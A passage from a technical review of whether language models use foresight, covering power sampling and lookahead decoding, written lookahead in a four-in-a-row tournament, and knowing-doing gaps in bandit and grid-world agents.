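| | Code | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | Science | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Math | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
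| | Code | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | Science | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on math for the Qwen models and beat it on code for all three models. Karan and Du conclude that the original models reason better than ordinary sampling reveals. Power sampling also produced more varied answers than reinforcement learning did. When a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was correct, the reinforcement-learning model gained little from extra attempts, while power sampling kept improving until it matched the original model.

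The comparison with reinforcement learning is less impressive on code, because the training used only math problems and made the Phi model worse at programming. The comparison with temperature 0.25 is more relevant to foresight, since both methods sharpen the same probabilities with the same power. Power sampling scored between 3 and 8 points higher than temperature 0.25 on math, but low temperature alone accounted for most of the improvement over plain sampling.

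Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models and averaged over eight runs. Karan and Du's method beat low temperature by 2 to 5 points on math and 2 to 4 on code. It made almost no difference on the science questions, apart from a gain of about one point for one model. Sharpening whole sequences therefore helps on some tasks, but less than the original results suggested.

Karan and Du's method also takes much more computation than ordinary sampling. They calculate that it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens on MATH500, where answers average 679 tokens. This multiplier grows in proportion to answer length, so it would be almost 18 for answers twice as long.

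Ji and colleagues replace the rewriting with an estimate of *ζ*. For each of eight likely candidates, their method has the model write eight continuations, called rollouts, and averages *p*(*z* | *y*)<sup>*α*−1</sup> over them. In the PLAN example, every rollout after GUESS has a probability of 1/6, so the estimate is 1/216 for GUESS, compared with 1 for PLAN. Multiplying the low-temperature weights by these estimates recovers the power distribution. For real text, the method works with blocks of tokens and looks only a limited distance ahead, so the result is approximate.

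This method solved 75.8% of MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about the same as Karan and Du's method, and took 0.22 minutes per problem instead of 2.5. But when Zhou and colleagues implemented it themselves, it took nearly twice as long as the other power samplers. The software used to run the model may explain part of the disagreement.

### Choices that later text can't undo

Karan and Du's algorithm can delete what it has written, which ordinary decoding never does. In ordinary decoding, the model can respond to an earlier token only by writing more text. If it has written "a" but needs "an" for "accountant", it can continue with "bookkeeper" or write "a, or rather an, accountant", but it can't delete the "a". Models that reason in writing often point out their mistakes and start again, but the mistakes stay in the context and can still lead to more errors, as wrong answers did in Sinha and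 colleagues' running totals.

At temperature 1, the model samples each opening as often as it should, so this early commitment doesn't distort the distribution. But it makes step-by-step sharpening more harmful, because a wrongly favored first token affects everything that follows. For example, once the model has generated GUESS, sharpening later tokens can't bring back the PLAN text.

Commitment also explains why rewriting from random positions is inefficient. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof whose strategy depends on an early choice. If the choice comes at token 20 of a 600-token proof, a random rewrite starts early enough to change it only one time in 30. The other rewrites mostly change details within the same strategy.

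Their method therefore rewrites more often from positions where the entropy of the next token has just risen sharply, which suggests that the model has several plausible ways to continue. They tested this by rewriting solutions to MATH500 problems 16 times from each of several positions. When they started from large entropy jumps, the number of different final answers averaged 63% of the number of rewrites, compared with 47% for small jumps. They also had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label the positions without being told which method had chosen them. It labeled 19.6% of the new method's positions as real decision points, compared with 5.6% of random ones. The new method raised accuracy on MATH500 from 73.1% to 79.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only from 79.5% to 80.2% for the stronger Qwen3-8B.

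Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, go further and skip blocks in which the model is nearly certain of every token. On HumanEval, 57% of blocks were of this kind. Their method ran up to 12.6 times faster than Karan and Du's with similar accuracy. When one token has almost all the probability, sharpening each step and sharpening whole sequences usually lead to the same choice. Most of the harm from step-by-step sharpening therefore occurs at a small number of uncertain tokens.

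### Looking ahead before committing

A decoding rule can look ahead before making a choice, instead of rewriting a bad one afterward. Ma and colleagues' Predictive Decoding does this with whole steps of a solution rather than single tokens. The model writes several possible continuations, each up to six steps long. The rule picks one at random, favoring those to which the model assigns higher probability, keeps only its first step, and repeats the process from there. Engineers use the same approach, known as model predictive control, to steer machines.

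Ma and colleagues measured the myopic gap of Llama 3 8B on two sets of math problems to find out how often ordinary decoding misses a more likely solution. They used search to look for the most likely complete solution. The gap was above 0.01 for 63% of problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 59% of those in MATH, which is harder. On GSM8K, it was above 0.01 for 77% of wrong solutions and 57% of correct ones.

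The search may have missed even likelier solutions, so the true gaps could be larger. The 0.01 threshold also excludes some gaps, since a gap can't exceed 0.01 on a problem where no complete solution has a probability that high. But more than half of the correct solutions had a gap, so missing the most likely text often did no harm.

The table shows the percentage of problems that the same model solved under each of three decoding rules. Beam search keeps several of the most likely partial texts at each step. MBPP is a second set of programming problems.

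| Test | Ordinary decoding | Beam search | Predictive Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 |
| MATH | 29.7 | 34.4 | 34.0 |
| HumanEval | 44.3 | 53.5 | 57.3 |
| MBPP | 33.5 | 33.6 | 38.4 |

Predictive Decoding needed about 22 times as much computation as ordinary decoding on the math problems and 26 times as much on HumanEval, though much less than beam search. It also helped larger models, raising Llama 3 70B from 90.1% to 93.1% on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B from 19.4% to 44.0% in a text-based household simulation where the model had to choose actions. However, a 6.7-billion-parameter programming model fell from 38.6% to 34.0% on MBPP.

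If the benefit comes from looking ahead, looking further should help more. On HumanEval, accuracy rose from 45.1% with one step of lookahead to 57.3% with six. On GSM8K, one step already gave 77.0% and six gave 78.5%, so most of the gain there didn't depend on distant consequences. The HumanEval figures are also noisy. Varying the number of continuations instead gave an accuracy of 54.3% with four, 50.6% with six and 57.3% with eight.

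### Does any extra computation help?

Better results from these methods don't prove that ordinary decoding wastes foresight the model already had, even though none of them changes the network's weights. They all generate far more text than ordinary decoding, and a model can do better with more attempts without looking ahead. Self-consistency, for example, samples several complete solutions and takes the most common answer. Ma and colleagues found that with eight samples it solved 80.9% of GSM8K, more than Predictive Decoding did, with well under half the computation. Predictive Decoding did better on MATH, with 34.0% against 31.8%. Ji and colleagues found that voting over 16 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 78.9% of MATH500, more than their own power sampler and slightly more than reinforcement learning.

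Zhou and colleagues made a fairer comparison by letting their baseline generate about as many tokens as their power sampler. The baseline sampled complete solutions at temperature 1 and kept the one with the highest average log probability per token. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a single low-temperature sample was correct 69.5% of the time, the baseline 75.7% and the power sampler 78.8%. About two thirds of the power sampler's improvement over the single sample therefore came from generating more solutions and choosing a likely one.

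In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that existing samplers don't reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. One of them, Power-SMC, keeps many drafts in parallel and copies the better ones. When the researchers ran it with 64 drafts, the effective number fell to about eight within 64 tokens, and by the end the drafts shared only six distinct beginnings. Changing the power hardly affected how likely the resulting texts were, although a higher power should favor more likely ones. At high powers, Karan and Du's algorithm accepted almost any rewrite that was more probable and rejected most others.

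The researchers then tried a simpler method that generates several drafts at low temperature and periodically replaces the less likely ones with copies of the most likely. It largely reproduced the gains of Power-SMC. This is strong evidence that the gains don't come from approximating the power distribution precisely. It is weaker evidence against the idea that step-by-step sharpening wastes information, because the simpler method also uses the probabilities of long stretches of text, which step-by-step sharpening ignores.

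### Likely answers can be wrong

In Ji and colleagues' original version of the PLAN example, the model is working out 2 + 2, and it gets the right answer 95% of the time after PLAN and 55% of the time after GUESS. Sharpening whole sequences raises the chance of a right answer from 71% to 86%, while sharpening each step raises it only to 74%. Sharpening whole sequences makes likely texts even more likely, so it improves accuracy only to the extent that likely texts are correct. If we swap the right and wrong answers but keep the probabilities the same, sharpening whole sequences lowers the chance of a right answer from 29% to 14%.

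In real models, the link between a solution's likelihood and its correctness is imperfect. Zhou and colleagues found that choosing the likeliest of several low-temperature solutions sometimes gave worse results than taking a single one. With Qwen3-8B, it lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 77.6% to 74.4%. Ji and colleagues got their best results with a power of 4 or 5 and did worse with 8.

Power sampling can also interfere with voting. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, combined it with self-consistency in nine pairings of models and tests. Accuracy fell in seven of them, by as much as 18.5 points, even where individual samples had become more likely to be correct. For example, suppose a model can reach the right answer through two solutions, each with a probability of 0.2, and a wrong answer through one solution with a probability of 0.25. The remaining 0.35 is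 scattered over many other wrong answers. With a power of 4, the right answer rises from 40% to 45%, but that wrong answer rises from 25% to 55% and now wins the vote.

The right answer loses because its probability is split between two solutions. The power distribution penalizes tokens with many continuations, even when those continuations differ only in wording. In the PLAN example, the six GUESS texts might be equally good explanations of a correct answer. A low *ζ* would then reflect the many ways of wording the explanation rather than poor continuations.

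### Was the foresight already there?

If a decoding method improves a model's answers by more than the same amount of computation could in other ways, the model's weights must have been sufficient to give better complete texts a higher probability. This distinguishes it from a model that fails on path-star graphs, since the failing model gives all the complete paths the same probability.

The claim that the network already had the foresight when it chose the token is stronger, because the rollouts may have created it. In the PLAN example, the original probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 already take every ending into account, as they should after good training. They don't contain *ζ*, which depends on how the probability is divided among the endings, and next-token training gives a network no direct reason to compute it. Rollouts supply this information by running the network many more times. They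 also let the model work out in writing what it might be unable to work out internally, such as whether a digit occurs an even number of times.

Ma and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3 gave to the steps of its GSM8K solutions with human judgments of whether each step was correct. The first wrong step usually looked as probable as a correct one, and the difference became clear only a few steps later. When GPT-3.5 rated partial attempts at household tasks, the correlation with human ratings was 0.13, which rose to 0.29 when it could also see the next three steps. The models gave little sign of recognizing a mistake until its consequences were on the page. (Three more steps didn't improve the correlation on GSM8K, where it fell from 0.42 to 0.38.)

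Talwar and colleagues instead trained the missing factor, *ζ*, into the network. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights so that the model's token choices reflect *ζ* when it samples at low temperature. The training rewards the model for writing texts that were likely under the original model, so it needs no reference answers. The fine-tuned model then generates text normally, without rollouts. It came much closer to the power distribution than the earlier samplers did, but it beat ordinary low-temperature sampling only on tasks that already suited the original model. If ignoring *ζ* were a major cause of mistakes, supplying it should have helped more consistently.

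Fine-tuning made it more likely that at least one of several attempts was correct, and the researchers take this as a sign of abilities the original model already had. But fine-tuning changed the weights, so this result can't show whether the original hidden states contained information about *ζ*.

A probe could test this more directly. Researchers could stop a model at the uncertain positions Zhou and colleagues identified, use rollouts to estimate *ζ* for the two likeliest tokens, and train a probe to predict from the hidden state which token has the higher value. For comparison, a second probe would receive only the prompt, the text so far and the next-token probabilities. If the first probe did clearly better on new problems, the hidden state would contain information about the future that the decoding rule does not use. If it did no better, the foresight gained from rollouts probably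 came from the extra runs.

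## Do models use the lookahead they write down?

Rollouts help a model choose by turning the consequences of each option into text. A reasoning model can write out these consequences itself in its chain of thought. If it writes that a move lets the opponent win and then plays that move, the necessary information was already in its context. Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in four-in-a-row and concluded that models write out lookahead but choose their moves almost as if it weren't there.

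### A tournament on a small board

The board has 4 rows and 9 columns. White and Black can play on any empty square, unlike in Connect Four, where pieces drop to the bottom of a column. A winning line of four can run horizontally, vertically or diagonally. The researchers chose this game partly because it is rarer online than chess, so models are less likely to play it from memory.

The researchers entered 27 models in a tournament in which every pair played four games, 1,404 in total. On each turn, a model received the rules and the current position, and most could reason in writing before they moved. The researchers analyzed 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, including DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-120B. The findings don't cover GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, which also played, because their developers release only summaries of their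 reasoning.

To measure the lookahead in a trace, the researchers had GPT-5 turn it into a search tree. Suppose a model considers the square in row 2, column 4, names two possible replies, and then briefly mentions row 0, column 3. The tree has two branches, one for each candidate move, and the first branch splits into two replies. GPT-5 included only moves the trace named as possibilities and left out descriptions of pieces already on the board.

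People also transcribed 140 of the traces by hand. GPT-5's tree matched theirs exactly in 75% of cases and had the same maximum depth in 98.6%. When the trees differed, they usually differed by a single move. GPT-5 missed somewhat more of the deeper moves but added about as many wrong ones, so extraction errors probably don't explain the main results.

### Many candidates, few replies

The average maximum depth was 1.78 moves, counting each player's moves separately. The shallowest model averaged 1.00, which means it never considered a reply, and the deepest averaged 3.48. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) estimated a depth of 4 to 6 for people playing the same game.

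Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote larger trees and won more games when the researchers raised its reasoning effort. Its weights were the same at both settings, so the extra reasoning must have caused the improvement, although it could have helped the model read the board as well as compare moves.

The researchers then used regression to predict each model's win rate from the breadth of its trees (the number of first moves it considered) and their depth. Breadth predicted win rate (*p* = 0.0025), but depth did not significantly predict it after controlling for breadth (*p* = 0.82). This is weak evidence that depth doesn't matter, because there were only 14 models and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply. A preference for breadth also isn't necessarily a mistake. *Some and Done?*, a theoretical study of human decisions, shows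 that many shallow simulations can lead to better choices than a few deep ones when resources are limited.

The hand-made trees also show that the traces contained little lookahead for the model to use. The 140 traces had 800 candidate first moves but only 186 replies, so at least 77% of the candidates had no written reply. We can ask whether the model ignored written lookahead only for the remaining candidates.

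### Four ways to choose a move

The standard way to use a search tree in a two-player game is minimax backup. It scores the positions at the ends of the tree, then passes the scores back toward the current position. It takes the highest score where the player moves and the lowest where the opponent moves, because it assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player.

In an example adapted from van Opheusden and colleagues, Black is considering two moves. The position scores 2.3 for Black right after move A and 1.8 right after move B. Black then examines three possible White replies to A, which lead to scores of 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would choose the first, so A is worth only 0.3 and B becomes the better choice.

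Chen and colleagues compared four rules for predicting a model's move. The full-tree rule uses minimax backup on everything in the trace. The myopic rule uses only the score right after each candidate move. The discounted rule mixes the two. If *h*(*s*) is the immediate score of position *s*, and *s*′ stands for the positions that the written replies lead to, its value when the opponent is to move is

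$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\min_{s'}V(s').$$

When the model is to move, the minimum becomes a maximum, and a position with no written continuation keeps its immediate score. Setting *γ* to 1 gives the full-tree rule, and setting it to 0 gives the myopic one. Each rule converts values into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, as a language model does with its token scores:

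| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 0.3 | 1.8 | 18% |
| Discounted, *γ* = 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 38% |
| Myopic | 2.3 | 1.8 | 62% |

The fourth rule, called no-tree, ignores the trace and scores every empty square on the board.

The scoring function counts groups of two, three or four pieces that could still make a line of four, subtracts the opponent's groups from the player's, and gives credit for pieces near the center. The researchers fitted its weights to each language model's moves. They dropped one of the 14 models because it produced too few usable trees.

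The myopic rule fitted the moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 remaining models. Of these two rules, only the myopic rule predicted the move correctly on 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree rule did on 512. In the discounted rule, the best value of *γ* was close to zero for every model. Both rules also beat the no-tree rule, but that comparison favoured them because the researchers had excluded turns on which the chosen move wasn't in the tree. The moves available to the tree-based rules therefore always included the correct one.

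To test whether the fitting procedure could distinguish the rules, they simulated moves from each rule and fitted both rules to them. For 12 of the 13 models, the rule that generated the moves fitted better in both cases. They also replaced the scoring function with a more general one that counts every mixture of the two players' pieces in each possible line of four. The myopic rule still fitted better for every model, but *γ* was no longer close to zero for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort (0.21), DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.23) and GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort (0.44). At least a few models may therefore give deeper moves some weight.

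### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A rule can predict a model's moves without describing how the model chooses them. For more direct evidence, the researchers deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again almost immediately, with no room for new reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled every paragraph of that reasoning by its purpose, the candidate move it belonged to and the depth of the moves it considered.

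Deleting only the paragraphs that announced the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves. The researchers kept those paragraphs out and also deleted everything about one candidate, either the chosen move or the unchosen move with the largest branch. They then restored some of the deleted paragraphs. The table shows the percentage of turns on which each model's move changed:

| Candidate and text deleted | First model | Second model | Third model |
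|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen move, whole branch | 32.0 | 38.8 | 60.2 |
| Chosen move, first-move paragraphs restored | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Chosen move, reply paragraphs restored too | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Unchosen move, whole branch | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Unchosen move, first-move paragraphs restored | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

The written reasoning affects the choice of move, since deleting the chosen branch changed the move far more often than deleting an unchosen one. But most of that effect disappeared when the researchers restored the paragraphs that mentioned only first moves, and adding the replies made almost no further difference.

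"Reply paragraphs" here are only those in which every move considered was a reply by the opponent. The researchers restored these but left out paragraphs that discussed a move together with its reply, or a longer line of play. The more important result is therefore in the second row, where nearly all the moves stayed the same although most of the deeper analysis was missing.

The last row concerns a different use of lookahead, ruling out a tempting move. In this case, the model could still read about the candidate move it hadn't chosen, but not the deeper analysis that might have counted against that move. It hardly ever switched to another move, but the text still contained the full case for its original choice, which would have made a switch less likely.

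### What the shallow paragraphs may contain

A paragraph can mention only a first move and still depend on deeper analysis. Suppose a model works through several lines and concludes, "Row 2, column 4 is strong because Black has no good reply." This sentence names no reply, so it counts as a first-move paragraph. The instructions to Claude had a separate label for verdicts that close the analysis of a candidate move, but the researchers didn't use it to decide what to restore. If such verdicts were common, the model could have used its lookahead to reach them and then chosen its move from the verdicts alone.

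To rule this out, one could delete the verdicts as well and keep only the paragraph that first proposes each move. One could also change the lookahead by adding, to the analysis of the chosen move, a legal reply that wins the game for the opponent, without saying what it means. A model that uses its written lookahead should then choose a different move.

The comparison of rules has a different weakness, as the example with A and B shows. A's value fell from 2.3 to 0.3 because the tree included White's replies to it. B kept its value of 1.8 because the tree included no replies to it, and White's most damaging reply might have lowered that value just as much. The search algorithm of van Opheusden and colleagues would examine B next, since it always extends the line that currently looks best, but a model's chain of thought may stop before doing so.

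If models examine their leading candidate moves in the most detail, the full-tree rule will often lower the scores of the moves they choose. The rule would then predict their choices badly even if the models had taken the replies into account. The simulations don't address this, because they generated moves only from the rules under comparison. A fairer test would compare only candidates whose replies the model had examined to the same depth.

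The myopic rule also includes some lookahead. Suppose Black has three in a row with an empty square at one end. If White plays elsewhere, Black still has the three and moves next. A scoring function that gives enough weight to the opponent's threats will score this position very badly, so the myopic rule will favor blocking. A full search would also favor blocking, because it would find Black's winning reply. Chen and colleagues found that the models that gave more weight to their opponent's threats won more often. "Myopic" describes the number of moves the rule simulates, and a player who follows it can still avoid an immediate loss.

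These objections narrow the main finding but don't overturn it. The deeper paragraphs had little effect beyond what the shallower ones already contained, and no rule based on full backup fitted the moves better. It is less certain that the models made no use of lookahead.

### Are people really more far-sighted?

The difference between 1.78 moves for models and 4 to 6 for people comes from two different kinds of measurement. For models, depth is the longest line of play written in the trace. Van Opheusden and colleagues couldn't observe what people were thinking, so they fitted a search algorithm to people's moves and measured the longest line of best play in the trees it built.

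They acknowledge that these depths are greater than players' reports suggest. Their algorithm plans the later moves only loosely, and it often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. When they added a rule that stops the search at that point, the estimated depth fell. A language model's trace may instead understate the model's depth, because the network could consider a reply without writing it down. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by fitting the algorithm used for human players to language models' moves alone, or by extracting search trees from what people say as they think aloud.

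The human data give only mixed support to Chen and colleagues' further claim that human performance depends mainly on deep search. Over five sessions, 30 players improved by about 90 points on the Elo scale, a rating system that originated in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. In another experiment, people planned more deeply when they had more time per move but didn't play any better.

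The human players in Chen and colleagues' comparison had also practiced. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play unfamiliar board games of the same general type, each for the first time. A rule that looks one move ahead and values both progress toward a line and blocking the opponent predicted their 9,892 moves better than a search about five moves deep. Late in the games, deeper searches came closer to predicting moves as well as the rule did. On this evidence, the language models resemble human beginners more closely than Chen and colleagues' comparison suggests. Beginners may be the more appropriate comparison for models that have probably seen little four-in-a-row.

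### Why might a model ignore its own analysis?

Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the short-sighted moves, without testing them against one another.

One possible explanation is that the attention mechanism may fail to perform the minimax backup, which requires finding the relevant verdicts in a long trace, matching each reply to the right first move, and taking minimums and maximums in the right order. The transformer architecture is capable of this operation. *Internal Tree Search Execution in Transformers* constructs transformers that carry out depth-first search, including scoring branches and backtracking. But this shows only that suitable weights exist, and ordinary training may not find them, as with the path-star puzzle.

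The trees in this game were also small, averaging about eight moves in the hand-transcribed sample. If models have difficulty with backup, the harder part is probably finding the moves in thousands of words, rather than comparing them. One could test this by giving the model its own tree as a short list, with a score for each final position. A model that still chose badly would have trouble with the backup itself.

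Alternatively, training may have taught the models to choose moves differently, such as by responding to the most obvious threat. This would often produce a good move, and a reward for winning doesn't specify how to win. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) provide some evidence from tic-tac-toe. They used reinforcement learning to train models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to find the best move, as determined by a complete minimax search. The trained models' accuracy ranged from 27% to 76%.

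In the most accurate model, training mainly strengthened the representation of how far the game had progressed. Strategic situations, such as having to block, remained weakly represented. When the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the model chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. A player that worked out each move from the rules should be more consistent, although some of the inconsistency could come from positions with several equally good moves. The result shows that training on minimax answers can produce something other than minimax. It doesn't show that this happened in the four-in-a-row tournament, because the models there were far larger.

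### When a short horizon is rational

The remaining explanation is that the models ignore distant positions because they predict them badly. Four-in-a-row involves no chance, but a model can still misread the board, overlook the opponent's best reply or place a piece on an occupied square. Each mistake makes the predicted moves after it unreliable. If each predicted move is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a line of six moves is correct with probability 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.53.

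Whether such a line is worth using depends on how good the model's choices are without it. Suppose a player must choose between two moves, and the difference between them becomes visible only *d* moves ahead. If the player predicts the whole line correctly, it finds the better move. If not, its verdict is no better than a coin toss. With an error rate of *ε* per move, its chance of choosing correctly is

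$$(1-\varepsilon)^d+\tfrac12\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^d\big)=\tfrac12\big(1+(1-\varepsilon)^d\big).$$

Suppose also that judging by the immediate position would give the right choice 70% of the time. The table shows the chance of a right choice for a player who trusts its lookahead instead:

| Error rate per move | Difference visible after 2 moves | After 4 moves | After 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 91% | 87% |
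| 10% | 91% | 83% | 77% |
| 20% | 82% | 70% | 63% |

With an error rate of 20%, lookahead helps at two moves, makes almost no difference at four and hurts at six. A player that knew its own error rate would ignore the sixth move even after predicting it.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues made a more general version of this argument for reinforcement learning in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). They proved that when an agent plans with a model of its environment estimated from limited data, planning over a shorter horizon than the true one can lead to better actions. One reason is that the agent picks the plan with the highest estimated value, and that estimate may be too high. With a longer horizon, more plans could have the highest estimate, so there are more ways for errors to change the choice.

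*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that intermediate planning horizons work best, and that the best horizon grows as the model of the environment becomes more accurate. But predicting the next step well doesn't guarantee useful long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a system that learns to predict its surroundings and plans with those predictions. On distant goals, the two versions that predicted the next step most accurately did worse than random actions. Three versions are too few to establish the cause, and they also differed in how much past information they used.

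People seem to adjust their planning in a similar direction. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026) found that people spent less time on their first choice when a task's outcomes were more random.

Distrust of this kind could easily explain why a language model ignores the sixth move, but the fits suggest that most models gave almost no weight even to the opponent's next reply. In the simplified example, a player would do better to ignore a line of two moves only if its error rate were above 37% per move. That threshold would fall to about 11% if judging by the immediate position were right 90% of the time, which is more plausible when the scoring function already detects obvious threats.

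Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often the predicted moves were legal or how often the predicted replies were the best available. A program could check both, and the error rates would show whether there was good reason to discount the predictions. A model may discount them because it estimates that they are unreliable, but the game has so far provided no direct evidence of this. It might instead have learned to ignore deep lines because they seldom helped during training, without estimating their reliability on each turn.

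Rational distrust should also vary from one position to another. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to choose a longer horizon where their predictions were more reliable, and the agents learned more efficiently as a result. Four-in-a-row is a natural test of this. If White threatens to complete a line, Black has to block unless Black can win at once, so the reply is easy to predict. A sequence of such threats can run for several moves with little uncertainty.

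A model that gives less weight only to unreliable predictions should therefore use deeper analysis in these forced sequences and ignore it elsewhere. If its choices were equally shallow in both situations, the more likely cause would be a failure to back up values or a tendency to judge by the immediate position. Chen and colleagues fitted a single *γ* for each model across all its turns, so their results can't distinguish these cases. Results from a single game also can't show whether the same is true of other tasks, including those where agents state a correct rationale and then act against it.

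## Why do agents that know the better action take a worse one?

The models that played four-in-a-row wrote down few replies to their candidate moves, so they often had little lookahead to ignore. A clearer test requires an agent that has worked out the right action just before it acts. If the agent then takes a worse action, researchers call the failure the knowing-doing gap. They have looked for it in tasks from pressing buttons to running an import business.

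### The button nobody pressed

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used a bandit task, in which the model repeatedly chooses among colored buttons. Each button gives a random reward around an unknown average, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. Trying a new button may mean giving up a good reward now for information that improves later presses, so a player who thinks only about the next press will explore too little.

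A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) handles this by adding a bonus to each button's average reward, which shrinks each time that button is pressed. In a simplified version the researchers used for training examples, a button with an average of 0.54 after four presses gets 0.54 + √(1/4) = 1.04. An untried button has an infinite value, so the algorithm tries every button once before it compares them.

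The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, write out the algorithm, calculate the value of every button and then press one. They counted the model as knowing the right button if its calculation ranked that button first, even if the numbers were slightly off. They called a press optimal if the model chose the button with the highest value of all, and greedy if it chose only the best of the buttons already tried.

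The calculation picked out the right button in 89% of decisions according to the paper's appendix, or 87% according to its main text. Even then, the model pressed the greedy button 58% of the time and the optimal one only 21%. (The introduction puts the greedy share at 64%.)

The scoring makes this gap narrower than it sounds. If the model has already tried the optimal button, the greedy and optimal choices coincide and the press counts as optimal. A press can therefore count as greedy only while some button remains untried, and working out the right choice then takes almost no arithmetic, because it is always an untried button. The scoring can also count one omission many times. A model that tried seven of ten buttons and then kept pressing one of them would repeat the same error on each of the remaining 43 turns.

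So the 58% reflects a persistent tendency to explore too little, which is short-sighted, more than a general inability to act on calculations. Another experiment supports this reading, because the model's results came close to UCB's when the researchers made it press every button once at the start.

They also used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions on their own written reasoning, with rewards from the game. Both versions then earned rewards closer to those of the best possible play. The smaller one explored less at first but ended up trying 12% more of the buttons. Adding a bonus reward for each untried button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. Training it to imitate UCB worked even better, and it matched the algorithm whether or not the examples included written calculations. A small model can therefore learn to explore if it is rewarded for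 exploring or trained on examples of exploration.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. But they measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, before any fine-tuning. Their evidence that it narrows is that the smaller models explored more and scored better after fine-tuning.

### Beliefs, values and moves

A written calculation shows only part of what an agent represents, so *The belief-action gap in language model agents* also uses probes. It applies them to 200 runs in which gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid. For each of the 3,194 decisions in these runs, the researchers estimated the agent's beliefs and values twice, before it reasoned in writing and just before it acted. To get an action to pair with the first estimate, they made the agent choose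 a direction without reasoning.

They divide the loss from each action into two parts. Suppose the agent's hidden state indicates an 80% chance that it is in cell 1, where only "up" is useful, and a 20% chance that it is in cell 2, where only "right" is useful. If a useful move is worth 1 and any other move 0, "up" has an expected value of 0.8 and "right" 0.2. An agent that moves right loses 0.6 by acting against its own belief, and this is the belief-action gap. The other 0.2 is what it would gain by knowing for certain which cell it was in. The averages were as follows:

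| Loss | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after | States new to the probes, before | States new to the probes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Uncertainty about the state | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

Across all decisions, acting against the estimated belief accounted for about two thirds of the loss before reasoning and a little under half afterward. Reasoning seems to have made actions more consistent with beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. The probe's best guess was within one cell of the agent's true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterward.

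These proportions are rough. The agent can see the whole grid, including its own position, so some of the "uncertainty about the state" may come from the probe rather than the agent. The estimated values are also weak predictors of the agent's choice among four directions, correct only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after it. The researchers fitted the values before and after reasoning separately, so the two sets of losses aren't strictly in the same units.

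The table doesn't capture bad preferences, because the researchers inferred the values from the agent's own moves. An agent that consistently preferred to walk away from the key would show no loss. To see whether the hidden states could support better choices, the researchers fitted the same kind of value model to the best moves instead of the agent's moves. In a separate test on a grid with four rooms, this raised the model's accuracy from 45% to 96%. The hidden states therefore contained enough information for a simple model to find the best move, though some of the improvement may have come from the model itself learning which parts of the grid lie near the goal.

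According to the paper, its measures don't identify the cause of each failure. In the three most direct cases, the agent walked into a wall, even though it correctly answered each time that the way was blocked when asked separately about its surroundings. But a separate question may prompt the model to work out something it hadn't considered when it chose its move.

Changes in the model's preferred move during the reasoning are more informative. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. In 161 cases the preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those, the model's answers to all six questions about its surroundings stayed correct. Mistakes about the current position can't easily explain those 66 changes. But the questions didn't cover the route to the goal, so a mistake about what lay several moves ahead could have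 gone unnoticed.

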